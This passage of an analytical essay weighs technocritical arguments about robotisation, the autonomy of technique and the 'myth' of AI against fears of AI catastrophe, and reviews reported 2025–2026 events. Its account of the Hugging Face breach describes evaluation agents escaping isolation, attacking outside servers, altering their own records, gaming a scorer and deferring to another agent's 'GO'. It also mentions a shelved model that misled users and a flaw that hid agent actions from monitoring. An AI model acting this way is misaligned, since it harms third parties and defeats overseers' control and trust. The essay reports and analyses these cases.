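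In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find the same flaw in an argument unrelated to Ellul. Some critics say that AI could destroy humanity only through human frailty, such as recklessness or greed, so people should work on the frailty and not on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues offer a counterexample in which separate researchers each behave responsibly, but their results are dangerous only in combination. The critics can reply that failing to check the combination was itself a frailty. But if they always reply this way, their claim becomes trivially true and no longer helps anyone decide what to do. "Technology is out of control" has the same problem if every attempt to control it counts as more technology.

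The myth argument has a milder form of this problem. Azaïs thinks the story of the singularity has the appeal of a fantasy, so that even arguments against it strengthen it. If so, nothing anyone says about the story could be evidence that its hold is weakening. This affects his account of why people fear the machine, but not his claim that nobody will build one, which events could refute.

Fatalism is harmful when someone proposes stopping a technology, because a reader who believes Heystee that calls for a pause will go unheard has no reason to join one. Some people who fear a catastrophe are just as fatalistic. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) invoke "Gabor's Law", the saying that people eventually do whatever technology makes possible, which is nearly the same principle that Ellul took from Soustelle's remark about the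 French bomb. They point out that more than 33,000 people signed the March 2023 call for a pause and that the industry carried on. This is fair evidence that a letter is not enough, but it is not evidence about a treaty, and countries did stop producing CFCs after they agreed on one.

Strict fatalism also undermines Heystee's own complaint that warnings about future machines distract people. Distraction does harm only if people could otherwise do something useful. If they have almost no power over technology, thinking about Bostrom's paperclip factory is no more futile than thinking about technique.

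### What survives without the nostalgia

Those who make these charges have shown where some people got their premises, but anyone can state the premises without those sources. A person is robotised if he can no longer do something that he could do last year and still wants to do, whether or not he is worse than his great-grandfather. Teachers could check for such a loss by comparing essays that the same pupils write unaided before and after two years of using a chatbot.

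El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite an MIT study in which people who wrote with ChatGPT showed less activity in parts of the brain associated with memory and creativity. The study is a start, but people also do less mental arithmetic while using a calculator, so the important question is how well they write afterwards. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also report that intelligence scores have stopped rising or have fallen in several rich countries. They rightly add that the fall began before most people used AI, and they mention screens, less book reading and environmental causes. The decline is therefore poor evidence against chatbots, though it might have interested Bernanos more, since he blamed machines in general.

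The autonomy argument can also be made without appealing to the old village. One could say that a technology is under control if the people it affects could change or stop it when enough of them wanted to, without giving up more than they would accept. This definition is informative because it classifies CFCs differently from leaded petrol in the 1950s. Saying that AI is out of control would then mean that competition prevents companies and governments from slowing down even when most of them would like to. One could test this by offering them an agreement that also binds their rivals.

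A sceptic can make the myth argument from the field's record alone. Azaïs recalls that Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and other pioneers wrongly expected machines to match human intelligence within a generation. He also notes that GPS, ChatGPT, a program that detects melanomas and an autonomous weapon have little in common apart from the name "AI". These are good reasons to be wary of forecasts that treat "AI" as one thing. They do not show that no particular system will ever be dangerous, since an autonomous weapon can be dangerous even if a melanoma detector is harmless. Pièces et main d'œuvre says that the term was coined in 1956 to disguise mere machine calculation, and that the machines make their users stupid. The first claim concerns only the name, and a machine that only calculates can still be dangerous, as a guided missile is.

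Any side of this debate can commit the genetic fallacy of judging a claim by its origins. The essayist on Chatonsky's site rightly observes that the line between human and non-human has been a main driver of exclusion and colonisation, which is a good reason to look closely at who is drawing it. But the abolitionists who insisted that a slave was a man relied on the same line, so we can't tell from its history whether a person differs from a chatbot in some way that matters. According to a Word on Fire essay, Bernanos foresaw that people would find it convenient to think him a sentimental old fool. The essay also quotes Winston Churchill's warning that the Stone Age may return "on the gleaming wings of science". Churchill had championed the tank and approved Britain's work on the atomic bomb, so nobody could attribute his warning to a dislike of machines.

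These restatements make the premises defensible but less useful for setting aside the fear of catastrophe. The strict version of autonomy made the future machine look like more of the same, while the modest version gives a reason to expect that machine. If competition stops companies from slowing down, a company that suspects its own system is dangerous may release it anyway, as researchers at the Center for AI Safety fear.

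### Present harm and future risk

Suppose, then, that the tradition is right about the present. A short calculation with illustrative numbers helps show whether this makes a catastrophe less likely.

A reader gives a 5 per cent chance to an AI catastrophe this century. Many researchers would choose a higher figure: in a survey of 2,778 of them that El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. The reader also gives a 50 per cent chance to the tradition's diagnosis, that machines have already made people docile. Her overall chance of catastrophe is an average of two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

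P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if docile) × P(docile) + P(catastrophe if not docile) × P(not docile)

She then studies Bernanos and Ellul and becomes 90 per cent sure that people are docile. How this changes her estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on how docility and catastrophe are connected.

| Assumed connection | Chance of catastrophe if docile | Chance if not docile | Overall, before reading | Overall, after reading |
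|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Docile people are worse at stopping a dangerous machine | 8% | 2% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Docile people are safer | 2% | 8% | 5% | 2.6% |

If docility has no effect on the risk of catastrophe, the reader should be as worried about catastrophe as she was before, however much she has learned about the present. She should be more worried if docile people are slower to question a machine or switch it off, which seems the likelier assumption about a system that escapes its makers. There is also a case for the bottom row. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two ways AI might cause extinction: a system could pursue goals that conflict with human survival, or people could use AI to do enormous harm. A population that lets the police search everyone may be safer from a poisoner who uses AI, as Bernanos saw with his city of policemen. So someone could argue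 that docility lowers the risk of misuse, though none of the three arguments does.

The distinction between escape and misuse also limits the myth argument, which addresses only the fear that AI will escape human control. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which researchers got an AI system for designing medicines to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. Even if Azaïs is right that the autonomous machine is a fantasy, he gives no reason to think that a murderer could not use a system like this one, which is not autonomous.

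A defender of the robotisation argument can accept the calculation and still say that the present harm is worse. Suppose everything that makes life worth living for everyone now alive is worth 100 units. If robotisation is certain and takes away a tenth of it, the loss is 10 units. A 5 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 5 units, so robotisation is the greater harm. At 15 per cent, the expected loss is 15 units and catastrophe is the greater harm. The ranking therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe, which Besnier and his co-authors do not estimate.

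The ranking also does not settle what people should work on. Suppose that a year's effort could either reduce the damage from robotisation by one hundredth, saving 0.1 units, or cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 4.8 per cent, saving 0.2. The effort would do more good against catastrophe, the smaller danger. Other numbers could reverse that result, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation does not depend on whether a harm is already happening.

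### Whether the warnings distract

The three arguments also rely on the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues examine the version that newspapers usually print, in which the present harms are bias, false information and invasions of privacy. In that version, talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies keep the debate on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harm.

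Funding for generative AI nearly octupled in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but ChatGPT may explain both the funding and the fear of AI. Tobacco and energy companies long dominated debates about their own products by playing down the danger. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as with the most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both kinds of rule together, so in that case they did not compete.

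Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased data would do little against a rogue system. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That is a reason to check their examples, which is easy to do for most of them.

Their evidence does not quite address the tradition's own complaint. Laws against deepfakes do not help anyone who has lost the habit of independent thought, and interest in AI ethics, which they measure partly by Google searches, can rise without anybody asking what Bernanos asked. Robotisation may have been losing attention all along, but governments gave it little attention before ChatGPT, so the fear of extinction cannot have drawn much away.

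Azaïs means a deeper kind of distraction, and if he is right, people who fear extinction should be unusually blind to the present. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane are a counterexample. In an article about extinction, they warn that people are gradually surrendering their critical thinking, and they cite Antoinette Rouvroy's idea of algorithmic governmentality, which Azaïs also uses. They also suggest that humanity might give way to machines slowly and without violence, which is close to what the Grenoble physicist expects. They are only two people, but they show that it is possible to fear both extinction and the loss of critical thinking, and to think the two are connected.

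### The same charges against the fear of catastrophe

Critics call the fear of AI catastrophe millenarian and unfalsifiable, and they say much the same about Bernanos and Ellul. It would be unfair to judge either the fear or the two writers by a gentler standard.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, finds six stages in religious stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a crisis that threatens humanity's survival, a rescue and a perfect age. Thelot matches each stage to part of the debate about AI. The Antichrist, who deceives people before he destroys them, corresponds to a superintelligence that pretends to be harmless, and the saviour corresponds to the engineer who solves the alignment problem. Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than two hundred failed predictions of the end of the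 world. Thelot concludes from the resemblance between the AI debate and the religious stories that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

Dismissing fears of AI catastrophe because they resemble the Christian story of the end of the world is an example of the genetic fallacy, which judges a claim by its origin. A flood forecast shares a warning, a disaster and a few people who escape by boat with the story of Noah, but that is no reason to doubt the forecast. The resemblance is also loose. The Christian story ends in a perfect age, which is what the people who hope to build superintelligence predict, whereas those who want to stop it mostly fear that everyone will die, with no paradise afterwards.

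The list of failed predictions is a better argument, because it concerns how a kind of claim has turned out in the past. But most of the people on the list relied on scripture or revelation, and nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, which was based on chemistry and proved correct, is a fairer comparison for a warning based on how computer systems work.

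Technocritics should be careful with the word "millenarian". Azaïs applies it to the 2023 letter, but Ellul listed God's intervention among the events that could upset his forecast, and Word on Fire praises Bernanos's message as "eerily prophetic". Thelot's question about who would benefit from a machine paradise is a good one and does not depend on the comparison with religion.

The charge of unfalsifiability is more serious. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) direct it at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that companies using present methods will end up with machines whose goals are alien to human ones, and that these machines will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues have an interest in the answer, since they run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs,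 and they open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. But their test is reasonable. They ask only for a theory that makes predictions about systems that come before a murderous superintelligence, and they say that Yudkowsky and Soares have none.

In their view, the pair treat friendly behaviour as a mask. They compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office. He could, logically, mean to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They call the pair's method closer to theology than to science because it uses long chains of reasoning about ideal, all-powerful beings that do not exist.

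Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that a company trains its chatbot over and over until it says friendly things, so its friendliness is weak evidence about what it would do with real power. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a waiter's smile is also weak evidence of his feelings. They also list behaviour that they did not expect companies to want, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot's outburst of antisemitism. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is human rather than alien, and that Hitler was a real person. If so, the behaviour is evidence against the theory, which means the theory can be falsified. Critics of Ellul have the same difficulty when they say both that events have refuted him and that nothing could. "Human" is also a flexible word. People have done almost everything, so it is hard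 to say what a chatbot trained on human writing would have to do to count as alien.

Whether a prediction is a useful test depends partly on what the other side expects. The prediction that AI systems will become general agents that sometimes deceive people can help settle a dispute between someone who fears AI and a sceptic who expects the systems to remain simple tools. It can't settle a dispute with Barnett and colleagues, because they also expect powerful agents. Two engineers may agree about how a dam has behaved at every water level so far and disagree about what will happen when the water reaches the top. The existing readings support neither forecast, and the optimist's is as hard to test as the pessimist's.

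Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will probably gain power gradually. They expect these systems to spend a long time in a middle range, as Microsoft does, too strong for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world. During that time, people can find faults and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that corrections made while a system is weak may not hold once it is strong enough to resist, and that there will then be no second attempt. They answer the argument about gradual growth with a story about dragons that will roast their keepers once grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues are right that the story gives little evidence about how fast AI systems will gain power.

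Some people who fear a catastrophe deserve the charge more fully. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane write that the lack of any empirical confirmation does not mean that extinction will not happen. That is true, but it is equally true of any imagined disaster. They also calculate that beside a machine with an IQ of 1,000, humans would make up 0.0001 per cent of total problem-solving capacity. The figure only restates their assumption that the machine would solve problems a million times better. They say that no warning can deflect the race, though a few pages earlier they say that regulation shapes technical progress. Bostrom's reasons are better because they describe a mechanism, in which almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and researchers can look for signs of it in weaker systems.

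Stronger claims need more evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that catastrophe is close to certain, so they need a theory strong enough to exclude the other outcomes. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent needs only a plausible mechanism that there is no good reason to dismiss. Likewise, the claim that machines are robotising many people is easier to support than the claim that technique has an iron law.

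### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about how to compare losses. A Christian who shares Bernanos's concern for the inner life may refuse to measure damage to it on the same scale as deaths. To that reader the illustrative units are meaningless, and fear of robotisation comes first whatever the probabilities. But extinction would rule out the recovery that docile people might still make. Bernanos expected the young to revolt against a world of machines, and extinction would make that revolt impossible.

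The arguments also depend on whether people can hold back a useful technique before it has done visible harm. Heystee mostly thinks they can't, and so do El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, although they reach opposite conclusions about which danger to emphasise. Many optimists about AI assume that people can. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one", and mention an argument that a superintelligence would need people to run its power stations and would look after them as people look after plants that make oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that anyone could count on stopping a machine once it was much cleverer than its makers. They have more hope for earlier decisions, which are the ones a pause would affect. If the strict version of autonomy is true, people cannot control those decisions either, and both Pinker's reassurance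 and the campaign for a pause fail.

People also disagree about whether concern about distant harms reduces concern about present ones. If it does, the tradition's heirs have a real complaint, and they could support it by finding money, laws or teaching time that moved from present harms to distant ones. If concern about one tends to lead to concern about the other, the heirs are arguing with likely allies.

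The most important disagreement is over whether a machine could turn against the people who run it and keep acting against them when they tried to stop it. The charges of nostalgia do not bear on this. Azaïs says it could not, Heystee defers to the experts, and Barnett and colleagues think people would notice in time and fix the fault. A system that resisted correction outside a laboratory test would count against Azaïs, and repeated failures to correct such systems would count against Barnett and colleagues. Many years of very capable systems obeying people, even when they had the chance not to, would count against Yudkowsky and Soares.

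## What the events of 2025 and 2026 show about the disputed premises

In 2023 Heystee wrote that "no particular machine has yet defiantly resisted us in a significant way". In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to explain why its systems had broken into another company's servers. The incident bears on both Heystee's statement and Azaïs's claim that the autonomous machine is a fantasy. The same period brought evidence on whether anyone can slow AI down, how close machines have come to general intelligence, and whether people who rely on them lose skills.

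### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, which could issue commands and pursue a task for a long time without a person approving each step. OpenAI had put each agent on an isolated virtual computer to keep it off the internet and out of contact with the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned an internal server into a message board, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took over servers there and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

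The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Most of the agents had already obtained answers by cheating, but some had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would reject an answer without a legitimate solution. Many then kept attacking Hugging Face because of this belief. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

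Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a shorter piece with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board within a week and that 700 joined the attack. Some tried to alter the records of what they had done. Others ended their own runs early so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own report, so readers must rely on OpenAI for both.

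In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's later evidence is less reassuring. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but gave priority to finding a solution. Another wrote that it should not harm outside systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents called the attack unethical and left. The agent that waited for "GO" was docile, as I. J. Good hoped machines would be, but it deferred to another machine.

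Heystee's sentence is now out of date. The agents defeated controls built to contain them, and their victim had no part in the test. But they were not "out-of-control" in his sense, because people could still stop them. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and then quarantined the research model, and it reports no resistance to either step. The agents' behavior resembled that of Bostrom's paperclip machine more than a rebellion, because they carried an assigned goal much too far.

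Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, calls the story of rogue machines a distraction. She blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices", and says that talk of autonomous models excuses the company while making its products look unstoppable. Much of OpenAI's own account supports her. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related fault in early July did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI also had monitoring software that would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but was not running it on these tests. It later found that giving the models the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could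 reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. Khlaaf denies that the models have autonomy or intent. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raises a related objection in an article that the university republished, where she criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the groups of agents as three successive "AI civilisations". The word certainly suggests more than the evidence shows, but Hugging Face lost control of its servers whatever we call the agents. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had then reinforced it. So people were responsible for the behaviour, as Khlaaf says, but none of them had meant to teach it. Unintended lessons like this are much of what worries people who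 fear an AI catastrophe.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Another incident followed in September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, a partner in the July investigation, also reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. Barnett and colleagues expect people to find and correct such faults while the systems are still manageable. So far people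 have corrected them, though usually later than they could have.

The strict version of autonomy holds that no society holds back an efficient technique for any reason but efficiency. The breach does little to support or undermine this version, because Ellul told his readers not to look for autonomy in an uprising of robots. The weak version, in which people do restrain techniques but late and with effort, describes the episode well. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests like these, but it could have done so about six weeks before the breach, when its own team saw the problem.

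### Pauses and their length

Heystee predicted that the social forces driving AI development would "not listen" to calls for a pause. In 2026 some of the most prominent calls came from inside the companies. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

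The companies also acted. OpenAI describes its August pause in the account of the breach, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date when its largest run restarted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the September pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports the delay at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

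| Decision in 2026 | Reason | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of the training of its latest models for release (August) | The Hugging Face breach and the abilities of its next model | Two weeks; its largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model reached the internet | Eleven days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model failed internal safety tests | OpenAI may train later models from the same base |
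| Anthropic delays the main training of its next flagship model (November) | Safeguards not yet good enough; no incident | At least six weeks; smaller research continues |

These decisions refute the claim that nobody can slow AI development. They are weaker evidence against the strict version of autonomy, because efficiency may explain some of them. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests it tried to use a tool without proper permission, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. Such a model is dangerous, but it is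 also a bad assistant, so a company might shelve it for efficiency's sake, as airlines retired Concorde.

Anthropic's delay is a better counterexample, since no accident forced it and its competitors had not agreed to do the same. But slowing down may also be profitable. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a fuller Chinese version of its article, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that each new model costs more than the last and that investors can more easily see a path to profit when companies stop racing. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the announcement. Its share price rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though a broker's recommendation and the company's entry into a major share index may also explain the rise. A defender of Ellul could therefore say that the delay was profitable, but he could say the same of almost any decision.

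A smaller case is harder to explain by profit. Employees of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, with help from the Tech Workers Coalition, won contractual protection against being replaced by generative AI. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026), an article on movements that resist the idea that AI is unstoppable, mentions the case. If the protection holds when replacing people would be cheaper, the strict version fails at Kickstarter. But a contract at one company is weak evidence about the industry.

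Competition has pushed the other way. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely fits what Ellul called automatism. *Pacing the Frontier* describes the same pressure from inside, saying that each company and each country has strong reasons not to slow down alone. Yet nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic delayed a model for six weeks. Competition made the company unwilling to bind itself in advance, but it did not prevent a short delay.

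Governments could remove the advantage of refusing to wait, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says voluntary steps are not enough and wants a federal law. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), his plan includes compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggests letting the government block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far machines may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. UA.News points out that they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

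The US government has shown little interest in slowing AI development. In September, the Associated Press published a report titled *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company is writing rules to keep out its rivals. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the argument about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also opposes a slowdown. Even a voluntary slowdown agreed among the companies could be illegal, since competitors who agree to produce less may be forming a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

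The weak version of autonomy fits this record well. The pauses mostly followed visible harm, lasted weeks and let much of the work continue. The companies do not yet have a rule that binds every rival, so whether one would last longer than the pauses is unknown. Heystee's view that people's power to direct technology will be "marginal at best" fairly describes 2026 so far, but it is still untested as a prediction about what a law could do.

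### Whether general machine intelligence is a myth

Azaïs called the autonomous thinking machine a figment of the imagination, and Besnier and his co-authors wrote that AI has nothing in common with human intelligence. Each claim could mean that machines do not think as people do, or that machines will never do most of the intellectual work that people do. Only the second reading can be checked against test results, and it has become harder to defend.

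ARC-AGI-3 tests players on small interactive puzzles without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The foundation obtained that figure with its standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9 per cent that day with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation considers the lower figure the fair one for comparison, and says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the range of human abilities. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on the software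 around it. The lower score is still impressive, since no system had reached one per cent six months earlier.

The results in mathematics are similar. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the collection, corrected many faulty problems in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but faulty problems cannot explain most of a rise that large.

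Work without a known answer is a harder test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were similarly uneven. They found software weaknesses that the developers had missed, but spent days trying to satisfy a check that the scorer never made.

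These results do not bear on consciousness, but the fear of catastrophe does not depend on machines being conscious, and very capable machines now exist. We don't yet know whether they will become reliable at long, vague tasks. The warning against treating "AI" as one thing still holds.

Azaïs also expected some kind of disturbance to jam the machinery. The clearest interruptions of 2026 came from people who decided to stop. This supports his forecast less than it supports his belief that responsibility lies with people.

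The speed of these gains matters for the weak version of autonomy. If people usually restrain a technique late, a delay as long as the one over CFCs does more harm when the technique changes greatly within six months. Ellul's idea of self-augmentation could also become literally true. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and Amodei's waiting period is meant to keep people involved at that point. The companies have a commercial interest in such predictions. The predictions don't support the strict version, which concerns whether people can hold a machine back, because a more capable machine may also give them a stronger reason to try.

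### Whether people lose skills

Of the claims made by Bernanos's heirs, the one about dependence has the best evidence, though that evidence shows something more limited than robotisation. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with their usual books, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or a version that teachers had set up to give hints instead of answers. Every pupil then sat an exam without help.

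During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent better than those with books, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent better. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had used books, and they did not realise that they had learned less. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had used books, despite their much higher practice scores.

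Adults learning a new skill show a similar effect. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to write programs with a tool they had not used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant saved about two minutes, which was not statistically significant. Those who asked it to explain things did much better in the quiz than those who let it write the code. Anthropic, which sells such assistants, published the study, so commercial interest is unlikely to have exaggerated the harm. But the quiz came straight after the task, so it measured what people had learned in about an hour, not the effects of years of use.

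Both experiments concern people who failed to acquire a skill, whereas robotisation involves losing one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent a few months afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the fall is real, the doctors lost some of their skill within months.

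This evidence shows that a person can become less capable without noticing, which supports the assumption in the earlier calculation that dependent people may be worse at catching a machine's mistakes. It doesn't show that people come to want only what machines can give, which was Bernanos's real fear, since the pupils and the developers may have wanted to learn as much as anyone.

The school experiment also counts against the strict version of autonomy, or at least against the all-or-nothing monism Ellul based it on. The teachers changed the chatbot's instructions, and the harm to exam performance mostly disappeared. Feenberg had this kind of redesign in mind when he described people finding new uses for the Minitel.

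The weak version still holds, because the harmful chatbot was the ordinary one, and pupils given a choice may well prefer the one that hands over answers. Hospitals face a similar choice after the Polish result. They could have doctors carry out some examinations unaided to keep in practice, as aviation regulators encourage pilots to fly by hand. The doctors would miss a few growths that the machine would have caught, but they could cope when it fails or is wrong. If people usually act only after visible harm, few hospitals will do this until a machine has failed.
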